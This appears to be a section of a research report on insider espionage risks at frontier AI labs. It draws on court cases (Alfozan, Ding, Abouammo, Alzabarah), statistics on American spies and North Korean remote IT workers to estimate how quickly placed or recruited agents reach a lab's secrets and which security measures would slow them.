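Court papers in Alfozan's case show some of what an ordinary OpenAI employee could and couldn't reach in 2026. He could use an internal AI assistant, and prosecutors say that about six weeks before the alleged bugging he asked it which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). But only executives and their assistants could reserve the room where the recorder was found, and he wasn't allowed to be there.

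Meetings in that room covered research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Anyone listening could learn about work across the company, much of it unfinished. An engineer with authorised access to one team's code would have seen far less of the lab's plans.

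### Two engineers accused of taking files

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal account, and over about a year he took more than two thousand pages on the chips and software that run Google's AI supercomputers. In June 2022 a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer, and he later founded an AI company in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

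To convict someone of economic espionage under American law, prosecutors have to prove that the thief intended to benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent connected with one, or knew that the theft would. They don't have to prove that a spy service was involved. Ding's conviction therefore doesn't establish that the Chinese state asked him to take the files, let alone that it had sent him to Google three years earlier.

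Xuechen Li joined Elon Musk's company xAI in 2024 and helped to develop its Grok models. In August 2025 xAI sued him, alleging that he had copied trade secrets the month before, around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI too. A judge dismissed that suit in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports. Nobody has alleged that a state was involved in the case.

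Li's case involves the same kind of access but no alleged spying. An engineer at a young lab can get access to valuable files within months of joining, whatever he intends to do with them. A lab that watches only for foreign agents could miss an employee who takes files to a competitor.

### What prosecutors say about Alfozan

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one count of "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

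OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September 2026, plugged into the back of a television, and the company concluded that somebody had put it there around 28 September. Gioino reports that cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days that month. OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files from the recorder's memory card. The company then put a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. The FBI arrested him four days later.

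By November prosecutors said they had also found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's own computer, including dozens of recordings from OpenAI throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Many of these involved "discussions of what may be trade secrets". At least one meeting included representatives of a foreign government, and he had sorted AI-made transcripts by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Constantin (2026) notes in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that, according to OpenAI, nothing shows that source code or customer data was also stolen.

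Prosecutors raised the allegations about Saudi Arabia when they argued that Alfozan would flee if released. They said he appeared to have considerable support from a foreign government. His wife and baby son left the country the day after his arrest, on one-way tickets that a Saudi military official booked and paid for. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his entire bond. Prosecutors also described frequent messages between him and a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI venture in the kingdom. He allegedly replied that he would stay at OpenAI until his shares had vested.

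His lawyers have an ordinary explanation for most of this. They say he bought the family's one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, because the couple planned to spend his two months of paternity leave there. The military official is married to his wife's sister, and she left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Alfozan was weeks away from an interview for American citizenship.

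Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in custody in October, but on 24 November he granted release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and an order not to leave Northern California. Alfozan was to pay half of the bond and three old friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had told him that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors answered that their investigation wasn't finished.

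The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that his Saudi connections still gave him a reason to flee. The court scheduled a hearing on the request for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His lawyer says he has complied with all the conditions of his release.

Alfozan can't count as a placed agent, because no public finding shows that Saudi Arabia tasked him before OpenAI hired him. The dates leave some doubt. Prosecutors say his messages with the royal ran throughout 2025 and 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), so some may have come before July 2025. But the royal was allegedly offering him a job that would have taken him away from OpenAI, and a handler would normally want a newly placed agent to stay.

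Prosecutors haven't said what he might have wanted the recordings for. If he made them, he could have been acting for a state, for a future business or for private reasons. Saudi Arabia recruited Twitter employees in the 2010s, but that isn't evidence that he was working for a state.

### Months from hiring to the alleged act

| Employee and company | Joined | Act | Months between | Alleged part played by a state | Outcome by early December 2026 |
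|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | 2019 | First upload, May 2022 | 29 to 40 | Theft to benefit China; no tasking before hiring alleged | Convicted |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | 2024 | Alleged copying, July 2025 | 7 to 18 | None | Suit against OpenAI dismissed |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | July 2025 | Alleged recordings, September 2026 | 14 | Saudi support alleged in bail arguments; not charged | Awaiting trial |

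The intervals for Ding and Li are ranges because only the years of their hiring are certain here.

These intervals start when the company hired the employee, whether or not any state had approached him by then, so none of them is a time-to-access. If a state had recruited one of these men five years before he joined, his time-to-access would be years longer than the figure in the table, and a man whom no state ever approached has no time-to-access.

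The intervals also end at the copying, which is too late to measure how long the employers took to trust Ding and Li with the files. Ding may have been able to open some of the files in his first month at Google but not copied them for three years. Li's alleged copying came as he was changing jobs, so its date reflects when he decided to leave xAI.

An employee must have been able to reach whatever he took by the day he took it, so these cases set an upper limit on the wait. Ding had useful access within 40 months of joining, and if the allegations are true, Li had it within 18 and Alfozan found a way to secrets within 14. The real waits could have been much shorter. Three people are too few for an average, and companies may settle many similar cases without going to court.

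Alfozan's figure also differs from the others in that he allegedly got round the limits on his access, whereas Ding used access that Google had given him for his work. The 14 months therefore don't show how soon OpenAI lets a new engineer into confidential meetings. They do suggest that an agent who is allowed to walk around the building could try to get secrets without waiting for promotion, though at a much greater risk of getting caught.

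### What would make the path longer

A lab can make its secrets take longer to reach by dividing them more finely or checking people more thoroughly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels for this (ISL1 to ISL5). Each matches one of RAND's five attacker levels, so ISL3 is for a lab worried about criminal groups and insiders acting alone, and ISL4 is for one worried about the standard operations of foreign intelligence agencies.

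The table lists the measures that apply most directly to staff. Its last column is a rough inference from the spy cases earlier in this report.

| Level | Measures that affect staff | Likely effect on a placed agent |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Basic security practice | Almost none |
| ISL2 | The first compartmentation of information, people and systems | She may have to get into the right team |
| ISL3 | Formal classification of data, a programme against insider threats, divided networks | A longer wait for a particular secret and more chance of getting caught |
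| ISL4 and ISL5 | Isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, limits on researchers' travel and communication | Months more before access, or years if the vetting requires citizenship |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think labs could probably start on the first three levels now. The top two would change how a company works and might need help from the government. A state that places an agent is a level-four or level-five attacker, so a lab at ISL3 would be using defences meant for weaker attackers.

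Compartmentation appears from ISL2 upwards and gets stricter at each level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting insights, because a lab can't lock its few most valuable insights away when any conversation may reveal one. Its effect on an agent depends heavily on what her state wants.

Suppose a lab divides its research into eight compartments and moves each person to a new one every eighteen months. An agent who starts in a random compartment and never repeats one would need an average of three and a half moves, or more than five years, to reach the one she was sent for. A state that would accept secrets from any of the eight wouldn't have to wait for her to move. The agent could also apply for a transfer, and a lab that moves its best people to its most important projects might send her to the target compartment within a year.

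Compartments also reduce how much an agent can send home. The hypothetical agent in the previous section passes on 28 discoveries in two years because she can see everything. If she could see only one compartment in eight, and discoveries were spread evenly among them, she would pass on three or four.

A background check to government standards would add months at most, judging by the cases of Guillaume, Koecher and Montes. All three passed such checks, and none of their hirings took longer than ten months.

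Requiring citizenship would make a bigger difference. American security clearances normally require it, so a lab that adopted all the government's rules could employ only citizens in its most sensitive jobs. Alfozan had been a permanent resident since 2020, and his citizenship interview was due in November 2026, so OpenAI would not have been able to give him one of those jobs until at least sixteen months after it hired him. For a foreign student without permanent residence, the rule could easily add a decade.

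These delays would also slow the lab's own work. If a company hires 2,000 people a year and each check takes eight weeks, about 300 new employees are waiting for clearance at any moment. A lab could let them start on less sensitive work, but frontier models come out every few months, and a researcher who waits two months may miss much of a project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights. A lab can protect a weight file by restricting access to a few servers, but to protect insights it has to restrict what people say to each other at work.

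The experts RAND consulted rated human intelligence as highly feasible for attackers at every level, along with threats from weak procedures or careless staff. A chatty researcher at a conference can leak an insight with no agent present. Vetting would not prevent that, but compartmentation would limit how much the researcher knew.

### Checking by nationality or by access

If a lab worried about foreign states checks foreigners hardest, almost all of the people it suspects will be innocent. For example, if it employs 1,000 foreign nationals and two of them are agents, treating every foreigner as a risk means wrongly suspecting 998 people. Suspicion alone also doesn't help the lab find the two agents.

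Those 998 people can leave. *Caught in the crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted at the end of a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Thinking about leaving is much easier than leaving, and people who felt strongly may have been more likely to respond. The figures still matter to AI labs because many of their potential hires are from China. MacroPolo, an American research group, found that researchers from China made up 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more than those from the United States.

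A lab that drove some of them away would lose their work, and the country they returned to might gain it. That country's government could then openly hire the kind of person it would otherwise have had to wait years to place in a lab.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who is spying. Montes, Myers and Squillacote were all Americans, and Koecher had become one before he applied to the CIA. This is partly because governments rarely give secret work to foreigners, but the cases also show that a state can look for citizens when an employer hires only citizens. A lab with the same rule would exclude many honest foreigners and push a determined state to use citizens instead.

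A lab can instead vet employees according to their access. If 150 of its 3,000 employees can see the code for its main training runs, it vets those 150, whatever their nationality, and anyone who later joins the group. A foreign engineer who works on billing would face no more questions than an American one. This costs less than vetting everybody, and employees are more likely to accept a rule that applies equally to their colleagues.

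Nationality would still matter, because government-style vetting asks about relatives abroad, foreign property and travel, and an immigrant will have more to explain than someone whose whole family lives in the United States. A lab would have to decide which answers matter. For example, an employee's brother-in-law in a foreign army might give a state a way to put pressure on her, or he might pose no risk.

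The group that needs vetting may also be larger than it looks. A lab can list the people who can reach its weights, but if it has not limited which employees can see which insights, it would have to vet most of its technical staff. Vetting based on access therefore works best after a lab has set those limits.

Alfozan worked on OpenAI's products and had no right to use the executive conference room. A lab that vetted staff according to their authorised access might have decided he needed little checking. If the allegations are true, the access that mattered was his physical access to the room's television, so a lab that bases its checks on access would have to check its cleaners too.

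## Recruiting people who already have access

An employee who joined a lab honestly can agree to spy for a state years later. The lab has already hired, checked and trained her, so the state doesn't have to steer her through a degree or hope she gets the job. Her work also gives her a reason to open the files. The state only has to wait while it contacts her, persuades her and gets its first delivery. The Soviets did this within months with Hall and Greenglass at Los Alamos.

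Court papers about two Twitter employees give dates for these steps at a modern technology company, in places to the minute.

### Two Twitter employees

In 2014 and 2015, a Saudi official cultivated two employees of Twitter (now X) who could look up the email addresses and phone numbers of people who criticised the Saudi royal family under false names. A jury convicted one of the employees. The other left the country and has not stood trial.

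Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, joined Twitter in November 2013 to look after prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. In June 2014 he arranged an office tour for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs and met Bader Binasaker, a close aide of Mohammed bin Salman, who is now crown prince. At first they discussed ordinary business, such as confirming that the prince's account was genuine. In December they met in London, where Binasaker gave him a luxury watch and they talked about @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. He began looking up the person behind the account shortly afterwards, according to the appeals court's opinion in *United States of America v. Ahmad Abouammo* (FindLaw). The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2020) dates the meeting to 5 December and the first search to 12 December.

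Binasaker sent $100,000 in February 2015, while Abouammo was still making searches, and two more payments of $100,000 each after Abouammo had left the company.

In August 2022 the jury found Abouammo guilty on six counts, including acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, and acquitted him of five counts of fraud, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent*. He had admitted looking at the account but denied passing anything on. The trial judge found no direct evidence that he had, but "a significant amount of circumstantial evidence". In December 2024 the appeals court upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentence in place of his original 42 months. The Supreme Court then overturned his conviction for falsifying an invoice, which didn't concern his conviction as a foreign agent. Prosecutors should have brought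 the invoice charge in Seattle, where he wrote the invoice, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) reports.

The case against Ali Alzabarah consists only of allegations. He is a Saudi citizen who came to the United States in 2005 on a Saudi scholarship, studied computer science and joined Twitter in August 2013 as an engineer who kept the site running. Prosecutors say Abouammo introduced him to Ahmed Almutairi, whose marketing company worked for the royal family. In *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement from November 2019, FBI agent Letitia Wu traced the contact from a fifteen-minute phone call on 16 February 2015. She wrote that within four days Almutairi had received Alzabarah's CV and had dinner with him.

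On 14 May Alzabarah flew across the country and spent less than twelve hours near Washington, where Binasaker was visiting with an official delegation. He had told his wife that the director of a royal's private office wanted to meet him. A week later he allegedly began searching users' private data. By Wu's count, Alzabarah had opened the data of more than 6,000 users by November. The later indictment gives smaller numbers, "dozens" of users in one passage and "hundreds" in another.

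| Step | Abouammo | Alzabarah (alleged) |
|---|---|---|
| Joined Twitter | November 2013 | August 2013 |
| First known contact | 13 June 2014 | 16 February 2015 |
| Decisive meeting | 5 December 2014 | 14 May 2015 |
| First search after it | 12 December 2014 | 21 May 2015 |
| From contact to search | 6 months | 3 months |
| Last known search | 24 February 2015 | 18 November 2015 |
| Left Twitter | 22 May 2015 | December 2015 |

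Saudi Arabia waited six months for the first man's searches to begin and, if the allegations are true, three months for the second's. In both cases the searches began a week after the decisive meeting, so almost all of the wait came before it. By the previous section's estimates, a placed agent takes nearly eight years to reach a lab's secrets if they start as a school-leaver and become an engineer, or nine months if they are someone a lab would already hire.

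Delivery was faster still. On 6 June 2015 Alzabarah allegedly opened four accounts between 12.20 and 12.50 in the afternoon. At 5.33 the same day Binasaker saved a note with details of the same four users. Koecher's service, by contrast, received its first CIA material eighteen months after he gained access.

Alzabarah was a recruit in place, because he could already see user data when Almutairi first called him. He had a scholarship and arrived in America ten years before his first search on the Saudis' behalf, but this is little evidence that they directed his career. Saudi Arabia has paid for many thousands of students to go abroad, and Wu alleged no tasking before 2015.

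The Saudis also benefited from Twitter's loose controls. Neither man needed private user data for his job, but Twitter restricted access to it only after December 2015. The Saudis could therefore get the data they wanted from either an engineer or someone who looked after celebrities. At a lab that limited each secret to the few people who needed it, a state would have to find one of those people, which could take much longer than three months.

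### An approach that failed

Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to recruit an engineer at GE Aviation, an American maker of jet engines. According to prosecutors, Xu wanted the technology behind a fan made of composite materials, which no competitor had been able to copy. In March 2017 the engineer received an invitation to speak at a Chinese university. About two months later he travelled to China and met Xu, who used a false name. The hosts paid the engineer's expenses and a fee.

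In January 2018 Xu asked the engineer for specifications and details of the design process. By then GE was working with the FBI, and the engineer was cooperating with both. He sent Xu a two-page document that GE had approved. Xu next asked for a list of the files on his work computer and suggested meeting in Europe. When Xu arrived in Belgium on 1 April 2018, the police arrested him.

Belgium extradited him that October. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him of attempted economic espionage and other charges in November 2021. A year later, a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

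Thirteen months after the invitation, Xu was under arrest, and the document he had obtained was one his opponents had chosen. Placing an agent might have worked no better. Xu also helped to direct Ji Chaoqun, the student who joined the US Army Reserve and never reached any secrets. Prosecutors said Ji's tasks included gathering background information on engineers and scientists whom the Chinese service might recruit. A service can use a placed agent to find recruits, so it doesn't always have to choose between placing agents and recruiting people who already have access.

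### Volunteers and recruits among 209 American spies

Three cases can't show how common each route is. The best-known figures come from PERSEREC, a research centre the US Defense Department set up in 1986 after the Navy radioman John Walker turned out to have spied for about 20 years. Its database covers 209 American citizens who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. Researchers coded each person's job, motives and methods, mostly from press reports and books. They included some people who were never convicted, such as defectors, if the evidence was clear.

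Herbig, whose 2017 study of the database supplied the interception rate cited earlier, divides the 209 by when they began.

| Began | People | Volunteered | Recruited | Stopped before passing anything | Spied for five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 34 | 33 | 6 | 25 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 47 | 27 | 29 | 19 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 39 | 27 | 19 | 12 |
| All | 209 | 120 | 87 | 54 | 56 |

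Of the 207 people whose route into espionage is known, 58 percent volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57, a little over a quarter, and friends or relatives recruited the other 30. A state that relied only on its own officers to approach people would have missed most of these spies.

Volunteers get caught early much more often than recruits. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* used a Defense Department database of 148 spies up to 1998, many of whom also appear in PERSEREC's database. Investigators stopped almost 40 percent of the volunteers before they passed anything on, but only 7 percent of the recruits. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier PERSEREC study of 150 people, found that all but one of those recruited by a foreign service had passed information.

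Part of the reason is that many volunteers were young and careless. Those stopped by investigators had a median age of 24, compared with 34 for those who succeeded. Some volunteers contacted embassies that the FBI was watching. A foreign service can choose people with better access and better judgment.

PERSEREC, however, counts anyone who was asked to spy as a "recruit", so not all of its recruits already had access when they were recruited. A student whom a foreign service won over and then steered into government would also count.

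### Few people sought access in order to spy

Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that "very few people" apply for access to classified information intending to commit espionage, and advised the government to put more effort into rechecking experienced staff. They didn't give a number. One of their few examples is Edward Buchanan, who admitted joining the Air Force with a plan to sell secrets. Investigators caught him in 1985, before his clearance came through.

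Herbig's later study adds John Yai, who worked for North Korea from the United States. He tried to get a government job and to plant other young Koreans in posts with access to secrets. He is known to have sent only public information. A court sentenced him to two years in prison in 2003.

These findings suggest that a lab should worry at least as much about its existing employees as about its applicants. But rechecking those employees may not catch a spy. At least six of the people in the 2002 study went through a security review and kept their clearances while spying.

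But these databases, too, contain only exposed spies, and a placed agent with years of training may be harder to expose than a soldier who telephones an embassy. They also reflect what governments chose to prosecute. Arrests rose sharply in the 1980s partly because new laws let prosecutors protect secrets in court. FBI agents posing as foreign buyers intercepted some of the spies.

The people in the databases also differ from the staff of an AI lab. Most worked for the government, the armed forces or their contractors. All were American citizens, so PERSEREC's list would exclude Alzabarah and any foreign researcher at a frontier lab. Herbig's list also includes leakers and people who broke export laws, so some of the 209 were not working for a foreign state.

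### When an employee says no

The data cover only people who became spies, so the 7 percent figure doesn't mean that 93 percent of approaches succeed. Nobody has a reliable count of the people who refused. The Soviets failed to recruit Oppenheimer and several other leading scientists, and Xu's target ended up helping the FBI.

A state can try someone else after an employee refuses to spy, but an employee who reports the approach can end the whole operation. Suppose one employee in ten would agree, two in ten would report the approach, and the rest would refuse and keep quiet. A state that approached them one after another would have a one-in-three chance of getting a yes before anyone reported it. If the lab persuaded four in ten to report, the chance would fall to one in five.

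The early stages can look harmless, so an employee may not realise there is anything to report. Abouammo's contact began with an office tour, and the GE engineer's with a university talk. Twitter required employees to tell their managers about any gift worth more than $100, but Abouammo did not report a watch he was later given and tried to sell for $42,000. Rules about gifts, paid talks and foreign consulting work can give an honest employee a reason to speak up while the relationship is still innocent, but they do little to stop someone who has already decided to hide it.

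### A limited choice of people

A state that recruits a target's existing employees may have a connection to very few of them. Almutairi remarked that Alzabarah was the only Saudi at Twitter. At the 3,000-person lab imagined in the previous section, 150 employees can see the code for the main training runs. If a state had a way to approach one employee in fifty, it could try 60 people across the company but only three who could see that code.

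An ideal recruit may also turn up at the wrong time. A state can't decide when a volunteer will come forward, and most of the Americans in PERSEREC's database were volunteers.

Some states have avoided this problem by using one person to reach another. Abouammo introduced Alzabarah to the Saudis. Herbig and Wiskoff found 13 people who had no clearance and relied on a friend's or colleague's. A recruit's own access can also improve. In November 2015, four weeks before Twitter confronted him, Alzabarah wrote a note thanking the Saudi official for his support and celebrating a promotion to the fifth of six grades for engineers.

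### Bribing people who are already well paid

Binasaker paid Abouammo $300,000 and gave him the watch. That might not tempt an experienced AI researcher. If she earned $1 million a year in salary and shares, it would equal less than four months' pay, and she would risk prison and lose any shares she had not yet received. Large payments to American spies have been rare. Among the people in Herbig's study who began spying after 1989 and whose payments are known, only three received $100,000 or more, and none received $1 million.

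A rich state could offer far more than that, but large sums are harder to explain. Pay also varies widely within a lab. An assistant or technician who earns a small fraction of a researcher's salary may be able to enter a sensitive room or see a useful document.

Money has also become a less common motive. Herbig found it among the motives of 28 percent of spies who began after 1989, down from 45 percent of those who began in the 1980s. About two-thirds of the recent spies whose payments are known received nothing, although investigators stopped many of them before they could be paid.

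A state can offer a career instead of a bribe. Ding received an offer to become a start-up's chief technology officer soon after he began copying Google's files, though nobody has shown that the Chinese state arranged it. In a July 2015 note, Alzabarah wrote that he wanted "a permanent position" that would secure his family's future. He also complained that others had taken credit for his work. Within a month of fleeing to Saudi Arabia, he was working for the foundation that Binasaker ran. For someone who plans to go home eventually, a senior job there may be worth more than a bribe, and the state can offer it openly.

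### Relatives, loyalty and grievance

In the same note, Alzabarah mentioned a problem of his father's. He called it trivial, wrote that "a phone call to the man in charge" would solve it, and said he had expected help in return for what he had done. If the FBI's translation is right, the Saudis had influence over him through his family without having to threaten anyone, because they could choose whether to solve his father's problem.

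Outright coercion seems to be uncommon. Fischer recorded it in six of 30 cases in which a foreign service recruited an American, and in none of the cases in which the American volunteered. Coercion does not always involve relatives. Irvin Scarbeck, for example, gave in to blackmail after a foreign service photographed him with a woman.

Twenty-one of Fischer's 30 recruits had foreign relatives, compared with a third of the volunteers. But in most cases the relative played no part in the recruitment, and most of these relatives came from friendly countries. Herbig and Wiskoff's study includes an exception, Ronald Humphrey, who gave documents to Vietnam in 1976 in exchange for information about his common-law wife, who was trapped there.

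These numbers may be a poor guide to a frontier lab, where many more employees are likely to have close family living under a government that wants the lab's secrets. Having such relatives doesn't make someone a spy, and most people who do would have good reason to fear that government's attention. If the security services visit an employee's parents, she needs to be able to tell the lab without losing her job. If she expects the lab to treat her as a suspect, she will probably keep the visit to herself, which will give the state more power over her.

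Some people will spy without money or pressure. Fischer listed ideology as a motive for nine of the 30 recruits, and Herbig found that divided loyalties helped motivate 22 percent of the most recent group. Grievance is more typical of volunteers. Disgruntlement or revenge helped motivate 32 of Fischer's 88 volunteers but only five of the 30 recruits.

Crises at home matter too. A quarter of the people in the 2002 study had gone through a divorce, a death or something similar in the months before they tried to spy. Millions of people have the same troubles and never betray anyone, so a lab can't identify spies by their troubles. But it can treat people decently during a crisis, which takes little effort and may remove a reason to listen to a stranger's offer.

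Researchers took all these motives from public accounts, in which a spy's explanation may be self-serving. The categories also overlap, since a person can be both angry at an employer and short of money.

### How long recruits last

Abouammo left Twitter a little over five months after his first search. He told the FBI that he left partly because of "mounting pressure" from his Saudi contacts. Twitter confronted Alzabarah just over six months after his first alleged search. The New York Times later reported that Twitter had received a warning about him in late 2015.

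Neither man lasted nearly as long as Montes (sixteen years) or Myers (twenty-two). But the Saudis had little gap between the two Twitter employees, since Alzabarah's alleged searches began the day before Abouammo resigned.

PERSEREC's spies generally lasted longer. Of the 155 who passed something on, 38 were active for less than a year, 61 for between one and five years, and 56 for five years or more. Careers of five years or more have become less common, with 12 of the 48 successful spies who began after 1989 lasting that long. The study's end date may partly explain the decline, because someone who began in 2012 could not have reached five years by then.

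Even a short stay at an AI lab can be enough to obtain its secrets. DeepSeek published its reasoning method about four months after o1 came out, so a recruit with six months on the right team could have supplied the details while they were still valuable.

A state can also approach people after they leave. Ten people in Herbig's study no longer had access and relied on what they remembered. One was Robert Hoffman, a submarine specialist who retired from the US Navy in November 2011. The following year the FBI sent him a letter that appeared to come from a Russian named Vladimir, and he agreed to help within hours. Over several months he wrote out secret information from memory and left it on thumb drives in a Virginia park, where he thought the Russians would collect it. A researcher who has just left a lab could also pass on its training methods from memory, and the lab could no longer monitor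 her work.

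## Remote hires and contractors

A state that wants to recruit a lab's employee has to find one who will agree. It can skip that search by getting its own worker hired for a remote job, or by going through an outside firm that the lab gives access to. Either can take weeks instead of years, but people who get in this way usually see less.

### North Korea's IT workers

North Korea runs the best-documented programme of remote hires. Its IT workers take jobs with foreign companies under false identities and send their pay home, where it helps fund nuclear weapons and missiles, according to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which several governments issued jointly in July. Many of the workers live in North Korea, China or Russia, and paid helpers elsewhere make them appear local.

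Estimates of the programme's earnings differ. The FBI estimates between hundreds of millions of dollars and $1 billion over five years, Fortune reports. The US Treasury says the schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024 alone, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Both can be right only if one year produced most of the five-year total, so the agencies are probably counting different things, or one estimate is out of date.

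The security firm CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that had hired these workers in the twelve months to August 2025, a rise of 220 percent, Fortune reported at the time. One firm's count must miss some companies, and part of the rise may come from better detection.

American prosecutors have mostly caught the helpers, because the workers are usually out of reach. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced actions across 16 states, in which investigators seized about 200 computers. In April 2026 two US nationals who had helped workers get jobs at more than 100 employers received prison sentences of 108 and 92 months, according to HR Dive. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced five more guilty pleas. The schemes involved affected more than 136 American companies, according to NE Herald's *North Korea’s high-tech crime ring busted*.

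CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* describes how the workers have also moved into new countries. In October 2026, South Korean police disclosed their first case, a suspected North Korean whom a private company had hired for development work the year before (Park 2026, *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*).

### Weeks to a first login

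Published cases rarely give both the day a worker applied and the day the employer gave him a working account. The best view of the early steps comes from *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026). The researcher talked their way into a North Korean group's chat channels and followed a new recruit called Jasmine through her first three weeks. She had no technical skills and had never been to a job interview, but the group wanted her for her spoken English and within days had her meet a client's chief executive. Colleagues who already had contracts with the same client did the technical work.

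If a client like that took two weeks to decide and another week to set up an account, a new member would be inside the client's systems about a month after she joined the group. The two weeks and the one week are guesses, and McKenzie describes only one group, which outsiders can't easily check. At a frontier lab, reaching anything worth stealing would take longer, perhaps the nine months estimated earlier for someone the lab would already be willing to hire.

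North Korea may start training a programmer years before he applies for a particular job, which lengthens his time-to-access, but it doesn't have to retrain him for each employer. A worker who loses one job can apply for another, so the state may have to wait only a month or two after picking a new target. Koecher's service, by contrast, took ten years to get him into a single job.

### Wages first, theft later

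The workers look for contracts mainly to send their salaries to the agencies they belong to. The pay from any one company is often small. The schemes in the November 2025 pleas earned over $2.2 million for North Korea, an average of about $16,000 from each of the 136 companies. A developer on $100,000 a year earns that in about two months. Unless the figure leaves out much of the pay, most of these jobs must have been short or part-time.

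Some last much longer. A cryptocurrency start-up had North Koreans on its payroll for almost two years, according to Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025).

A worker who lives off his salary has a good reason not to steal, because an employer who notices will stop paying him. That may be why some workers turn to extortion only after they are discovered. WaterISAC's *North Korea IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) quotes an FBI notice about workers who held stolen data and code for ransom after companies discovered them, and in some cases published the code. They must have copied it while they still had access, so a company that finds such a worker should assume he has already taken what he could reach.

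Others steal money directly. *'We've got a live one.'* (2026), an NBC News report, describes a worker whom prosecutors charged in 2025 with taking more than $700,000 in cryptocurrency from a company in Georgia.

Ransom demands and missing money are hard to overlook, so the public cases probably understate how often workers quietly copy secrets. Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024) lists company secrets as a second aim of the programme. A worker placed by a state that cared more about secrets than wages would never send a ransom note, and the company might take him for an ordinary developer who left after a year.

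### What AI companies have seen

AI companies are among the targets. Google said in May 2025 that it had seen North Koreans applying for its jobs, Axios reports. The agency that found clients for Jasmine's group offered start-ups staff for work including "AI automation". McKenzie is highly confident that the agency is a front, though no court has found that it is.

One victim in the June 2025 cases was reportedly a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, where a worker accessed export-controlled technical files. The contractor was not building frontier models, so the case is weak evidence of what such a worker could reach at OpenAI or Anthropic.

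No frontier lab has publicly confirmed hiring a North Korean. Nine security officials told Axios that every Fortune 500 company they had met had done so by accident, though they work mostly with companies that have this problem, so they may overestimate how common it is. Google's parent company is in the Fortune 500, so if they are right, Google may well have hired one. But most of Google's huge staff never work with its most capable models.

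The NBC report describes an attempt that involves no North Korean applicant. Researchers found fake job-application sites that imitated cryptocurrency and AI companies, including Anthropic, and infected genuine applicants' computers with malware. The attackers meant to use the malware once a company had hired the applicant, who wouldn't know she was helping anyone. They still have to wait for that to happen, and since labs reject most applicants, they would need to infect many people to reach one future employee. A lab can largely close this route by never letting new staff work on their own computers.

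### Why a frontier lab is harder to enter from home

In Jasmine's group, one person talked to the client while others wrote the code. A lab can disrupt that arrangement with several hours of in-person technical interviews, since whoever attends must be able to do the work. The governments' alert recommends in-person interviews but warns that the workers increasingly use stand-ins, some of whom meet employers face to face.

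Few stand-ins could pass a frontier lab's interviews. A state that had one would do better to have her take the job herself, as an ordinary placed agent who lives near the office under a name that passes a background check.

Office work makes it even harder to use a stand-in, because the person who came to the interview has to return each day, work beside colleagues and explain recent results. Someone living in another country can't do that, and neither can several people sharing one job.

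If a lab owns and manages the laptops that staff use at home, it can check where each laptop is and whether someone other than the employee is operating it. It can also block employees from copying files to private accounts. For its most sensitive work, it can require a machine that never leaves the building.

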